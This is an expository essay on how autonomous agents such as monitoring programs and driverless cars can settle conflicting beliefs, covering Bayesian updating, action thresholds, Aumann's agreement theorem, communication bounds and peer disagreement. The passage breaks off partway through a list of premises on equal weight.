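# How autonomous agents can resolve conflicting beliefs, and when their disagreement is irresolvable

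## Conflicting beliefs in a shared domain

An autonomous agent is a system that forms beliefs about its surroundings and acts on them without step-by-step instruction. Examples include driverless cars and software that monitors an industrial plant and opens or closes its valves. Two agents working in the same domain can form beliefs that cannot both be true. For example, one car may believe that the road ahead is clear while another believes that the same road is blocked. Philosophers study such cases in the epistemology of disagreement, which concerns how a thinker should respond on learning that someone else disagrees. Engineers care about these cases because agents that act on conflicting beliefs can obstruct one another or cause damage.

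The agents can often settle the conflict themselves by exchanging reasons or checking their instruments. When they cannot, the decision may fall to the responsible human experts, those competent to judge the question and accountable for the decision.

Agents can form conflicting beliefs even when none of them is malfunctioning. *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems* (2022), a formal study of systems that decide for themselves ("doxastic" means "to do with belief"), starts from the fact that such a system has no direct access to the true state of the world. It must choose its actions based on the history of its own beliefs, and two agents rarely have the same history. In *Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems*, Saidi, Schmickler and colleagues (2025) consider four vehicles at an intersection with a pedestrian in it. Each views the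 pedestrian from a different distance and angle, so one may detect a person where another detects nothing. They also give a way to define a shared domain. Each system has a set of statements about the environment on which it can form beliefs, and two systems can conflict only where their sets overlap.

### Two agents and one water tank

Suppose agents A and B both monitor the same tank of drinking water. Each has a credence in the claim that the tank is contaminated, which is the probability it assigns to that claim. An agent's credence before a given piece of evidence arrives is its prior. A and B both start at 50%, so they have a common prior, an important assumption in the theory of disagreement.

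A now tests a sample and the test reads positive. How far this should move A depends on the likelihood ratio of the result: how many times more probable the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. Say that A's test reads positive on 90% of contaminated tanks and on 10% of clean ones. The ratio is then 90 to 10, or 9. The rule for updating is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

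A prior of 50% is odds of 1 to 1. Multiplying by 9 gives odds of 9 to 1, which is a credence of 90%.

B runs a different test on its own sample and gets a negative result. The test is negative for 20% of contaminated tanks and 80% of clean ones, so the likelihood ratio of a negative result is 1/4. Because this ratio is below 1, the result counts against the claim, and B's odds fall from 1:1 to 1:4, a credence of 20%.

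Both agents started with the same prior, applied the same rule, and reached the right credence for the one reading each had. But A considers contamination very probable, while B considers it fairly improbable. The tank is in only one state, so one of the readings is misleading, and neither agent can tell which from its own reading.

An agent with both readings would multiply the prior odds by both ratios: 1 × 9 × 1/4 = 2.25, or odds of 9 to 4, which is a probability of about 69%. Averaging A's 90% and B's 20% would give 55%. The combined figure is closer to A's because a positive result on A's test is stronger evidence for contamination than a negative result on B's test is against it.

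The 69% figure depends on two conditions. First, the tests must err independently, meaning that once we know whether the tank is contaminated, one test's result gives no further information about the other's. If both samples ran through the same dirty pipe, multiplying the ratios would be a mistake. Second, the agent must start with a prior of 50%. An agent that started at 10%, perhaps because it knew the tank had a good record, would have prior odds of 1 to 9 and would reach 20% after the same two readings. Sharing the readings therefore closes the gap between A and B, who start from the same prior, but it would not close the gap between A and an agent with a different prior.

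### What counts as a disagreement of belief

Two agents disagree in belief when they take incompatible attitudes to the same claim, which both understand in the same way and as referring to the same time.

On the simplest picture, an agent can believe a claim, disbelieve it, or suspend judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) counts two people as disagreeing when they take different attitudes from these three, so a believer disagrees with someone who suspends judgement as well as with someone who denies the claim. It then extends the word to any difference in confidence, while conceding that this use is slightly artificial. Attitudes are incompatible here if no single agent could coherently hold both at once. Credences of 90% and 20% in the same claim are incompatible, and so are 90% and 89%. Counting such small differences does no harm once we consider the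 consequences for action, although it looks like a reason to reject the extended use.

Engineers often prefer a coarser definition of disagreement. Saidi and colleagues treat a belief as either "true" or "false", and two systems disagree when they assign different values to the same statement. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) defines a disagreement as two AI consultants giving different initial answers to one question, and its protocol deals with cases where one of the answers is correct. Both definitions fit A and B well enough, since A would answer "contaminated" and B "clean". But they hide how far apart the agents are. If an agent answers "true" whenever its credence is above 50%, then agents at 51% and 49% disagree while agents at 51% and 99% agree, even though the second pair may have far more reason to talk.

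Some cases only look like disagreements of belief. The easiest to miss is the confusion of a reading with a claim about the tank. A's statement "my sample tested positive" and B's statement "my sample tested negative" are both true, and they don't conflict because each is about a different sample. Saidi and colleagues' example, "a pedestrian has been detected", invites the same confusion, because one vehicle may have detected a pedestrian that another has not. Their more detailed version, that a pedestrian is blocking a certain road segment, is about the street rather than anybody's sensors, so the vehicles can disagree about it.

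Two agents can give conflicting answers because they use a word in different senses. Suppose A calls water contaminated if it contains any harmful bacteria, and B calls it contaminated only if the count exceeds the legal limit. They could agree on the exact number of bacteria per litre and still disagree about whether the water is contaminated. David Chalmers's paper *Verbal Disputes* calls this kind of dispute verbal. As a first approximation, it defines a dispute over a sentence as verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in it and the dispute arises wholly because of that disagreement. One of its examples comes from William James. A man circles a tree while a squirrel keeps to the far side of the trunk, always facing him. Bystanders who agree about every movement of the man and the squirrel argue over whether he goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round"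 means being north, east, south and west of it in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it.

A dispute is usually verbal if it would vanish once the parties agreed on what a word means. A and B can check this by dropping "contaminated" and stating their credences in a bacterial count instead. Chalmers points out that the meaning of the relevant words still has to be settled when the question is whether somebody has broken a law. An operator with a legal duty to shut down "contaminated" tanks is in that position, and testing more water will not settle what the word means.

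**Claims about different times.** If A sampled the tank at 2 p.m. and B sampled it at 3 p.m., after somebody had flushed it, A's claim that the tank is contaminated and B's claim that it is not may both be correct. MacFarlane (2006), in *Relativism and Disagreement*, uses this kind of case to show that two people don't necessarily disagree when one accepts a proposition the other rejects. In his example, one person asserts at 2 p.m. that Joe is sitting, and another denies it at 3 p.m. MacFarlane tries adding the condition that the acceptance and the rejection cannot both be accurate, but this is still not enough. Suppose Mary accepts at noon that the number of flies in the room is odd or even, and Tom rejects this at midnight. They cannot both be accurate, because Tom is bound to be wrong, but they don't disagree, because Mary was thinking about noon and Tom about midnight. Requiring a single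 shared proposition also rules out some real disagreements. Somebody who denies at midnight that Socrates was sitting twelve hours ago disagrees with somebody who accepted at noon that Socrates is sitting, although the two propositions are tensed differently.

MacFarlane keeps the test as a working account despite its flaws because he has no better one to offer. A and B can avoid the puzzles about Joe, Socrates and the flies by including the time in their claims. "The tank was contaminated at 3 p.m." is the same claim no matter who considers it or when. They still face a question of evidence, since A's reading from 2 p.m. bears on the state of the tank at 3 p.m. only to the extent that contamination tends to last.

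Two agents can agree on the facts and still have conflicting goals or plans. A and B might have the same credence in contamination, but A wants to close the supply because it prioritizes safety, while B wants to keep it open because a hospital depends on it. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, part of a report by the autonomous agents and multi-agent systems research community, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) distinguish disagreements about facts, plans, priorities and values. They argue that uncertainty about a fact calls for inquiry, competing proposals call for deliberation, and conflicting interests may require negotiation. They object to running every exchange as a fixed number of debate rounds, because this blurs the distinctions and gives no principled criterion for when the conversation has achieved its purpose. They add that a disagreement need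 not be a sign of error, because people may legitimately rank values differently. They write about people and agents working together, but their argument also applies to two agents that serve different people or have different instructions.

A disagreement over whether to close the tank can be restated as a disagreement over the claim "we should close the tank". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy restates disagreements over action this way for the sake of uniformity, but warns that an important difference between belief and action remains. Its example is a doctor, Laksha, who must choose between surgery and continued medication for a patient. Her colleagues are divided, and all of them regard it as a close call. Laksha should suspend judgement on which treatment is better, but she cannot suspend treatment, because if she goes on investigating for days, she has in effect chosen not to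 operate. Similarly, the tank's valve is either open or shut even while an agent is undecided about the water.

**Contradictory sensors inside one agent.** If A carried both tests itself, one reading positive and the other negative, it would have conflicting evidence but no one to disagree with. By the arithmetic above, it would arrive at 69%. A and B differ only because evidence that one agent could have held is split between them. An often-analyzed example of conflict between autonomous vehicles also begins with contradictory sensors inside one agent.

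### Two cars and one lane change

*Dynamic Conflict Resolution Using Justification Based Reasoning* (Damm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2019) considers two cars on a two-lane motorway. One is heading for an obstacle and wants to move into the left lane, where the other is approaching from behind. The first car's radar indicates that the approaching car is fast, but its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, indicates that it is slow.

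The car groups its evidence into the largest sets that are free of contradiction, rather than averaging the two signals or discarding one. Each set represents the possible worlds that fit it. In some of these worlds the approaching car is fast, and in others it is slow. The car then looks for a strategy that achieves its goals in all of them. If there is one, the car can follow it without resolving the contradiction. For example, a car whose goals allow it to drive slowly can stay in its lane until the other has passed, which works whether the other is fast or slow.

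Trouble starts when no strategy works everywhere. Suppose the car prefers to pull out behind the other car if that car is fast, and in front of it if that car is slow. Now the right manoeuvre depends on a fact that the car does not have. Damm and colleagues say that an agent believes it is in a possible conflict when every strategy that would achieve its best attainable goals with the other's help could fail in some world it considers possible, because the other agent there pursues its own best goals instead. They then propose four steps, each of which asks for more cooperation and gives up more privacy or freedom of action than the step before:

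1. The agents share observations. The approaching car reports that it is fast. The car that wants to change lanes trusts this report more than its own sensors, discards the worlds in which the other is slow, and plans to pull out behind it.
2. They share strategies. The approaching car is fast now but might brake, which would upset the plan. Asked about this, it answers that it will not slow down, and the worlds in which it does so drop out.
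3. They share goals. If the approaching car does not answer the question about braking, the other car can ask it to respect its goals. The approaching car agrees to adopt them, and therefore stays fast.
4. They agree which goals to give up. Suppose both cars want to go fast and the obstructed car wants to change lanes at once, so that they cannot both have everything. They choose the set of goals with the highest value among those that a joint strategy can achieve. In the example this keeps both cars free of collisions and lets the car in the fast lane go on driving fast, while the other car waits.

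Only some of this concerns belief. Damm and colleagues introduce their topic with Johan Galtung's analysis from peace research, in which conflict has three aspects: opposing actions, incompatible goals and inconsistent beliefs. The conflict that sharing observations resolves is the clearest case of inconsistent beliefs. One car believes that the approaching car is fast at a given moment and the other is undecided about the same claim, which is enough for a disagreement on the Encyclopedia's account. Sharing strategies also changes a belief, but that belief is a prediction about what the other car will do, and the other car can more or less make its answer true by sticking to it. When the cars share goals, the approaching car makes the prediction reliable by taking on a commitment, not by revealing an existing fact. Two cars may need to agree which goals to give up even if they have the same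 beliefs.

A and B cannot resolve their disagreement through a commitment or bargain, as the cars do in the last two steps, because neither would change whether the water is contaminated. If they agree to treat the tank as clean and it is not, people who drink from it will still fall ill.

Sharing observations is therefore the step that applies in both cases, but it is harder at the tank than on the motorway. A car is best placed to know its own speed, so it makes sense for the other car to defer to it. Neither A nor B has a similar advantage in observing the water. Each would have to trust the other's stated error rates, and if A doubts that B's test is as good as B claims, the calculation that gave 69% does not apply.

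The proposal has limits even for traffic. Damm and colleagues implemented it on what they call a toy example, a simulated two-lane road on which two agents hop from position to position. They analyze only a single moment and leave time limits to future work. If no strategy remains after the agents have tried to agree which goals to give up, the algorithm stops with the conflict unresolved. A resolution would then require "an outside arbiter", but the algorithm does not specify who that should be.

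### When a difference in credence matters

A and B disagree in belief, but whether they need to do anything about it depends on how they would act on each credence.

Suppose that the only decision is whether to close the supply. There are two ways to go wrong. Closing a clean tank is a false alarm, and leaving a contaminated tank open is a miss. Write *F* for the cost of a false alarm and *M* for the cost of a miss, where each is the extra harm compared with having chosen correctly, and write *p* for the agent's credence that the tank is contaminated. Closing the tank goes wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. Leaving it open goes wrong with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *pM*. Closing is the better choice when

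(1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*

which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The quantity on the right is the action threshold, the credence above which acting on a claim is better than not acting, given the costs of each error. It equals the cost of a false alarm divided by the summed costs of a false alarm and a miss. Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) covers decisions like this, where different errors carry different penalties. The derivation uses the general rule, stated in lecture slides from LMU Munich, of choosing the option with the smallest expected cost. Multiplying both costs by the same positive number leaves the threshold unchanged, so the agents only need to judge how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, without assigning an exact cost to illness.

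If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for closing the tank is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. A at 90% and B at 20% are both above it, so both close the tank. B thinks the tank is probably clean, but closing it is still rational. On B's credence, closing has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 units, and leaving the tank open has an expected loss of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8. The LMU slides also note that it can be better to choose the less probable class.

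If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. A would then close the tank and B would leave it open, but there is only one valve, so they must settle on one action. The table below shows each agent's choice at several thresholds, and the last column shows the choice of an agent that has both readings.

| Cost of false alarm to cost of miss | Action threshold | A (90%) | B (20%) | Both readings (69%) |
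|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 10% | close | close | close |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | close | leave open | close |
| 3 to 1 | 75% | close | leave open | leave open |
| 19 to 1 | 95% | leave open | leave open | leave open |

For this decision, the difference between A and B matters only if the threshold lies between 20% and 90%. Agents at 90% and 89% disagree in the extended sense of the word, but they will almost never act differently, so their disagreement rarely matters. Pooling the evidence does not always favour the agent with the more striking result, since the combined credence supports A's preferred action at a threshold of 50% but B's at 75%.

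*Response Generation in Collaborative Negotiation* presents an older model of dialogue between collaborating agents that similarly leaves some disagreements alone. It treats conflicts of belief among autonomous and heterogeneous agents as inevitable, but opens a negotiation over a conflict only when it is relevant to the current task. The threshold makes this idea precise, but only for a single yes-or-no decision. A and B can both close the tank at a threshold of 10% without agreeing, and their disagreement may come back an hour later if they have to decide whether to drain and disinfect it. That is expensive, so the threshold could easily be 50%.

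Two agents can also hold the same belief and still disagree about what to do, because their priorities give them different thresholds. Suppose both have a credence of 30%. One weighs a miss nine times as heavily as a false alarm and closes the tank, while the other weighs them equally and leaves it open. A further test might move both credences above or below both thresholds, which would end the disagreement over this tank. But the agents would still weigh the two errors differently, and measuring the water can't resolve that difference.

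At a threshold of 50%, A and B have a genuine conflict, because they hold incompatible credences in the same claim, understood in the same way and about the same time, and there is only one valve. They can take four kinds of step. In persuasion, they give each other their reasons, through anything from passing on a test result to a structured dialogue of argument and counterargument. In self-testing, an agent checks its own sensors, data or reasoning; A might run its test on water known to be clean. In consultation, they ask agents outside the dispute for evidence or a judgement. If no permitted step can settle the matter with the evidence and time available, the disagreement is irresolvable, and the remaining step is referral, in which the agents hand the decision to people.

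## Why ideal reasoners cannot knowingly go on disagreeing

Suppose A and B tell each other only their credences. A announces 90%. B knows that A started at 50% and knows the error rates of A's test, so it can infer that the test was positive, because A would have announced 10% after a negative result. B multiplies its own odds of 1 to 4 by 9 and announces its new credence, 69%. A can then infer that B's test was negative, because B would have announced 97% after a positive result, so A moves to 69% as well. After two announcements they agree, although neither has reported its test result.

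In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a theorem that explains why agents like these cannot stay apart. It has three premises:

- The agents have a common prior. This covers every possible state of the world, including the evidence that each agent might receive.
- Each agent updates by Bayes' rule, as A and B do when they multiply odds by likelihood ratios.
- The agents' current credences in the claim are common knowledge. Each knows both credences, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

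If all three hold, the two credences are equal. Such agents can disagree for a while, but they cannot "agree to disagree", that is, hold different credences with common knowledge of the difference. Neither agent needs to know the evidence behind the other's credence.

### Why the theorem holds

A state is a full description of everything relevant, including what each agent's instruments show. An agent's evidence divides the states into groups. The agent knows which group contains the true state, but not which state in that group is the true one. The proof has five steps.

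1. Start with the true state and add every state that A cannot tell apart from it. Add every state that B cannot tell apart from any of those, then do the same for A again, and continue until nothing new comes in. Call the resulting set S. A fact is common knowledge exactly when it holds throughout S, because every chain of the form "A thinks it possible that B thinks it possible that..." ends at a state in S.
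2. S consists of whole groups of A's, with none cut in two. It also consists of whole groups of B's.
3. Suppose it is common knowledge that A's credence is *p*. Then A's credence is *p* in every one of its groups inside S. Averaging over groups that all have the value *p* gives *p*, so the prior probability of the claim, given S, is *p*.
4. If it is common knowledge that B's credence is *q*, the same reasoning shows that the prior probability of the claim, given S, is *q*.
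5. The agents have the same prior and S is the same set, so *p* = *q*.

The last step depends on the common prior. The first four steps do not rule out agents with different priors assigning different probabilities to the claim given S.

### An exchange of announcements

Aumann's theorem concerns agents whose credences are already common knowledge. In 1982, the economists John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis showed how credences can become common knowledge. The agents take turns announcing their current credences, and each updates on the other's announcements. If there are finitely many possible states, the agents reach the same credence after a finite number of announcements.

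Suppose the plant is in one of nine equally likely states. The tank is contaminated in states 3 and 4 and clean in the rest. The true state is 1. A's instruments show only which of three groups the state belongs to: 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. B's show only whether it is in 1–4, 5–8 or 9. A knows that the state is 1, 2 or 3, so its credence in contamination is 1/3. B knows that the state is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so its credence is 1/2.

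Before either agent announces anything, each knows the other's credence, because B's credence is 1/2 in every state that A considers possible, and A's is 1/3 in every state that B considers possible. But these credences are not common knowledge. B cannot rule out state 4, and in state 4, A could not rule out states 5 and 6, where B's credence would be 0. So B does not know that A knows B's credence, and this gap is enough to let their credences differ.

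The table shows what happens once they start talking.

| Announcement | What the speaker would announce in each remaining state | Ruled out | Still possible for all anyone has announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1/3 | 1/3 in states 1–6, 0 in states 7–9 | 7, 8, 9 | 1–6 |
| B: 1/2 | 1/2 in states 1–4, 0 in states 5–6 | 5, 6 | 1–4 |
| A: 1/3 | 1/3 in states 1–3, 1 in state 4 | 4 | 1–3 |
| B: 1/3 | 1/3 in states 1–3 | none | 1–3 |

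A's second announcement repeats its first, but it is the one that changes B's mind. In state 4, A would have learned from B's announcement of 1/2 that the state was not 5 or 6, become certain of contamination, and announced 1. Because A repeats 1/3 instead, B can eliminate state 4, and B's credence falls to 1/3. Neither agent learned anything new about the tank from the first two announcements, but B's announcement of 1/2 made A's repetition informative.

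### Agreement can leave evidence unused

In the nine-state example, the agents end up with the same beliefs they would have had if they had pooled their evidence, though this does not always happen. A's evidence leaves states 1–3 possible and B's leaves 1–4, so together they leave 1–3.

Suppose somebody tosses two fair coins, shows one to each agent, and asks both how likely it is that the coins match. Whichever side an agent sees, the other coin has a 50% chance of matching it, so both agents announce 50%. They agree at once, and their credences are common knowledge. But each agent would have announced 50% whatever its coin showed, so the announcements reveal nothing about the coins, and repeating them would not help. If either agent had said which side it saw, the other would have known whether the coins matched.

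The tank example would have the same structure if the water were safe only when two valves were in the same position, and A could see one valve and B the other. Both agents could then stay at 50% indefinitely, even though a single message about a valve's position would settle the question. In the exchange that opened this section, announcing credences worked as well as sharing readings only because each possible reading led to a different credence. Agents that can share their readings should therefore do so, even if they already agree.

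Aumann's theorem guarantees only that the agents' credences match. Kong and Schoenebeck (2023) and Frongillo and colleagues (2023) study when agreement also pools the agents' information. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as open the related question of when the agents settle on an approximately correct estimate.

### How many messages agreement takes

Agents that told each other everything they knew would agree, given a common prior, but they might not have time to do that. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suspected that this was why honest, rational people go on disagreeing. In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), Aaronson found that the suspicion was wrong. Two agents with a common prior who take turns announcing their credences will come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most

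1 / (δε²) messages.

Here ε is the tolerated gap and δ is the tolerated chance of failure. To get within 10 percentage points with a 10% chance of failure, the agents need at most 1/(0.1 × 0.01) = 1,000 messages. To get within 25 points with a 25% chance of failure, they need at most 64. The bound does not depend on how much the agents know.

The proof uses the average of an agent's squared credence. An agent with a credence of 0.5 has a squared credence of 0.25. If it learns the truth, its credence becomes either 1 or 0, with equal probability. Its average credence is still 0.5, but its average squared credence has risen to 0.5. In general, learning spreads credences out and so raises the average square.

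When A announces its credence, B's new credence reflects both the announcement and B's own evidence. Aaronson shows that the average square of B's new credence exceeds the average square of A's by the average squared gap between the two. If the gap is larger than ε with probability at least δ, the increase is more than δε². Since a credence is never above 1, its average square is never above 1 either, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such increases.

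The messages can also be very short. A bystander who shared the prior and heard the whole conversation, but had no evidence of its own, would have a credence that each agent can work out. Each agent can then send only "high", "low" or "medium", depending on whether its own credence is above, below or close to the bystander's. The number of messages needed is still of order 1/(δε²), although the constant in Aaronson's proof is much larger.

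Agents can sometimes agree faster by exchanging other information than by announcing their credences. Aaronson constructs a case in which A and B hold alternating pieces of a chain, and each piece matters only in combination with its neighbours. If they announce credences, each announcement settles one difference and makes the next piece relevant, so they need almost 1/ε² messages. They could instead agree after one message each by sending several pieces at once, with more random noise added to each successive piece.

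After A announces 90%, it should expect B's next credence to be 90% on average. In the tank example, A thinks there is a 74% chance that B's test was positive, in which case B will move to 97%, and a 26% chance that it was negative, in which case B will move to 69%. The weighted average is 90%. Unlike these agents, people rarely enter an argument expecting to win the other side over so completely, or to be won over so completely themselves.

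Aaronson's guarantee is also limited because its probability of success is calculated from the agents' shared prior. The theorem therefore shows only that both agents should expect to agree quickly. If their prior is badly wrong about the world, the true state may be one that both consider extremely unlikely, and the conversation could then take far longer.

### Agents with limited computing power

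Counting messages leaves out the work of computing them. If 30 on-or-off facts describe the plant, it has more than a billion possible states, and an ideal agent needs a probability for each one.

Aaronson proposes that agents estimate their credences by sampling possible states. Agents could agree trivially by ignoring their evidence and all announcing 50%, so he requires them to imitate ideal reasoners closely. An observer with unlimited computing power, who sees the agents' evidence and a transcript of their conversation, must be almost unable to tell the difference. The agents add a little random noise to their messages to hide small errors in their estimates. The amount of computation does not depend on how many facts describe the world, but it grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶). Even for the loose target of 25 points (ε = 0.25) and a 25% chance of failure (δ = 0.25), that expression, which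 appears in the exponent, equals 4⁹, or 262,144. Aaronson accepts that the procedure is not practical.

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces ideal reasoning with a weaker requirement that an algorithm can meet efficiently. It considers two parties who assess a new case each day over a long series of days, such as a doctor and a predictive model assessing patients. Each day, the two parties see different information about the case, exchange predictions until they agree, and then learn the outcome.

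Each party's predictions must be calibrated given what the other party has just predicted. For example, on the days when A announces 70% right after B has announced 40%, the tank should turn out to be contaminated 70% of the time. If both parties meet this requirement, then over a long enough series of days, their predictions come within ε of each other after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days. This is the same bound as Aaronson's, but the agents need neither a common prior nor Bayesian updating.

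Calibration can stand in for the common prior in Aumann's proof because it holds both agents' announcements to the same outcomes. Suppose that B always responds to A's 90% with 20%. A is then calibrated only if the tank is contaminated on 90% of those days, and B only if it is contaminated on 20% of them. Both cannot be true, so at least one agent has to change its announcements.

Collina and colleagues also prove that the final predictions are more accurate, by squared error, than either party's initial ones. They show how to convert any predictive model into one that meets the requirement, whoever it is talking to. They note that debates between language models have a similar structure, but those debates take place in ordinary language and without a formal assumption of calibration.

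A and B mainly need to agree on what to do with the valve, so they are even better served by a version of the protocol in which the parties exchange recommended actions instead of probabilities. They stop when each judges the value of the other's recommendation to be within ε of the best action's value, with outcomes valued from 0 to 1. This takes at most 1/(εδ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of days. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the limit is 100 rounds instead of 1,000. The parties must evaluate actions with the same utility function, so the protocol won't help agents that differ in how they weigh false alarms against misses.

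Without a common prior, A and B would need feedback. They would have to face many similar cases and find out the truth afterwards, perhaps from a laboratory culture the next day. For a single conversation about a single tank, Collina and colleagues prove their guarantee only for Bayesian agents with a common prior.

### Many agents and many questions

A real plant may have more than two monitors. If the agents share a prior, Aaronson's result extends to *N* agents who each talk only to their neighbours, provided messages can get from any agent to any other. The number of messages is then of order *Nd*²/(δε²), where *d* is the largest number of links a message may have to cross. Collina and colleagues obtain a limit of 2*n*/(ε²δ) rounds for *n* parties. Only one party needs to be calibrated with respect to all the others, and each of the others needs to be calibrated only with respect to that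 party.

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks what happens when *N* agents have to agree on *M* separate questions and start with different priors. The paper is about getting AI systems and people to agree on objectives such as honesty and harmlessness, but the mathematics covers any quantity that agents want to estimate. Nayebi proves that in some cases any method of communication must exchange at least on the order of

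*MN*² log(1/ε) bits.

Doubling the number of questions doubles this minimum, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. No amount of computing power or rationality removes this minimum. Nayebi concludes that people should choose a short list of values for AI systems rather than try to encode every value.

Nayebi also gives a procedure for reaching agreement. The agents exchange credences until a single prior could account for all of their current beliefs. They adopt that prior and then follow Aaronson's protocol. The total number of messages is at most of order

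*MN*²*D* + *M*³*N*⁷/(ε²δ²),

where *D* is the number of states in the largest question. With a common prior, the amount that the agents knew made no difference to the number of messages. Here *D* brings it back, and for a plant with 30 on-or-off facts *D* exceeds a billion. Limited computing power makes matters worse: Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, an earlier version of the work, finds that the time needed by computationally bounded agents grows exponentially.

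A more basic problem is that the step that constructs a common prior relies on the agents learning something new for as long as they disagree. The agents with priors of 50% and 10% reach 69% and 20% after seeing the same two readings. Each knows all of the other's evidence and can predict its next announcement, so it is hard to see what either could learn from hearing it. The procedure seems to need evidence that, once combined, could single out the true state, and the two readings at the tank do not do that.

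### How far the premises can be relaxed

Common knowledge is hard to achieve over an unreliable link. If A's message may get lost, B has to confirm that it arrived, but the confirmation may get lost too, and no finite number of confirmations produces common knowledge. A version of the theorem still holds when common knowledge is only approximate. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet showed in 1989 that if the agents are nearly certain of each other's credences, nearly certain that the other is nearly certain, and so on, then their credences must be close together. The maximum gap shrinks to zero as the agents approach certainty.

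The agents also need to understand how each other's evidence works. B could interpret A's 90% only because it knew how A's test behaves. In Aumann's model, a state of the world includes what the agents know, so the prior already covers any doubt about A's test. Aaronson points out that the prior also covers many everyday explanations for disagreement. If people interpret a sentence differently or weigh the same evidence differently, a common prior would assign shared probabilities to all the possible interpretations and weightings. The result therefore depends mostly on the assumption that the agents share a prior.

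Ziv Hellman showed in 2013 that agents with nearly common priors must have nearly equal credences once those credences are common knowledge. But priors of 50% and 10% are far enough apart to lead the agents to different actions. If the threshold for action is 50%, the agent at 69% closes the tank and the one at 20% leaves it open.

Economists have long disputed whether rational agents should have a common prior. Stephen Morris argued in 1995 that rationality does not require one. Bayesian theory specifies how an agent should update its prior, but it largely leaves the choice of prior open, much as it leaves open what the agent prefers. Faruk Gul objected in 1998 that, in many applications, there was never a time before the agents received their private information. The prior is then only a way to describe their present beliefs, and it is unclear why it should be the same for everyone.

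One reply is to ask where the different priors came from. If two people have different priors because they had different teachers, we can treat the teaching as evidence and go back to a time before it, when they had the same prior. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, as Aaronson recounts, extend this argument to genes. If you knew that you would hold the opposite opinion with different genes, how confident should you be in the one you have?

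Hanson's *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* develops the point. An agent can be uncertain about which prior it would receive, and Hanson calls its probabilities over the possible priors a "pre-prior". If the process that gave A a prior of 50% could just as easily have given it B's 10%, A has no reason to trust the 50% more. Agents that keep different priors must therefore disagree about how they got them, with each believing that its own prior came from a process more closely connected to the truth.

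Aaronson thinks the common prior is a poor idealization for understanding disagreement, partly because nothing seems able to determine what it would be. Human genes cannot determine it, because a prior covering everything would also have to cover the experiences of beings without those genes. One proposal assigns higher probability to whatever a shorter computer program can produce, but the result depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language. Aaronson replies to Hanson's argument that working out what you would believe with somebody else's prior is very different from adopting that prior. He thinks having different priors is part of what makes two people different people. He does not conclude that every prior is rational, since "rational" would then have no meaning.

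I find Hanson's argument stronger for A and B than for people.

A monitoring program's starting value is not part of anyone's identity, and an operator can usually look up where it came from. Suppose B's 10% reflects the tank's past record, while A's 50% is a factory default. A should treat the record as evidence and adopt the 10%. Given both readings, the agents will then agree on 20%. If instead two engineers guessed different starting values, neither agent has a reason to favour its own, but Hanson's argument does not determine which value both should use.

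## Whether an agent should give way to an equal that disagrees

When the agents exchanged announcements, each could work out the evidence behind the other's credence because it knew how the other's evidence worked. Often an agent won't know this. Suppose each agent runs a trained model that turns thousands of sensor values into a single credence, and neither can give its reasons in a form the other can check. A then learns only that B, which is about as good at this job as A, has reached a credence of 20% where A has reached 90%. Philosophers disagree about how far this alone should move A's credence.

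### Who counts as an equal

An agent's epistemic peer is another agent that is about as well informed and reliable on the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists factors that affect an agent's chance of answering correctly, including ability, evidence, background knowledge, time and bias. Peers can differ on these factors, so an agent with weaker evidence can still be a peer if it reasons better.

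In one of the Encyclopedia's examples, two students, Janice and Danny, often get different answers to maths problems. When they have differed, each has been right 40% of the time, and both have been wrong the other 20%. Danny should therefore expect that, if they differ on the next problem, each is equally likely to be right. Being equally likely to be right when they disagree is a stricter condition than being equally reliable overall. Somebody who is sure that the planet is warming may think that a friend, Taylor, is just as likely to judge the matter correctly, yet be 95% confident that Taylor would be wrong if they disagreed. That confidence comes from the person's own belief about warming, whereas Danny relies on a record of past disagreements.

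Artificial agents can readily build a record like Danny's, because an operator can log every verdict and compare it with a later laboratory culture. Imagine 1,000 tanks, half of them contaminated, on which A and B use the tests described earlier. A judges 90% of them correctly and B 80%, so they are not peers. If the tests err independently, A will answer "contaminated" and B "clean" on about 130 tanks, and about 90 of those will be contaminated. That is 69%, the same figure that came from multiplying the likelihood ratios. B can reach it without understanding A's test, by counting how often A was right when they disagreed in this way.

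On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of two disagreeing agents is right, so agents with equal overall accuracy must each have been right in half of their disputes. But the direction of the disagreement matters, because one agent might be right in most of the disputes in which it answers "contaminated" and wrong in most of the others. A log of a hundred tanks would contain only about 13 disputes of the kind that A and B now face, too few to tell 69% from 50%, and a newly installed agent has no record. The Encyclopedia suggests that when there is no good reason to think either party better placed, each should respond as it would to a peer.

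### The case for meeting in the middle

The standard example comes from Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). Five friends add a 20% tip to a restaurant bill and split it equally. Two of them do the sum in their heads. One becomes highly confident that each person owes $43, and the other that each owes $45. They have equally good records at such sums, and neither is unusually sharp or dull that evening. Christensen holds that the one who got $43 should now give the two answers roughly equal credence.

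The Encyclopedia divides the reasoning into three premises:

- Defeat: learning that a peer disagrees gives you a reason to think you are mistaken.
- Equal Weight: that reason is as strong as the reason your own opinion gives you to think you are right.
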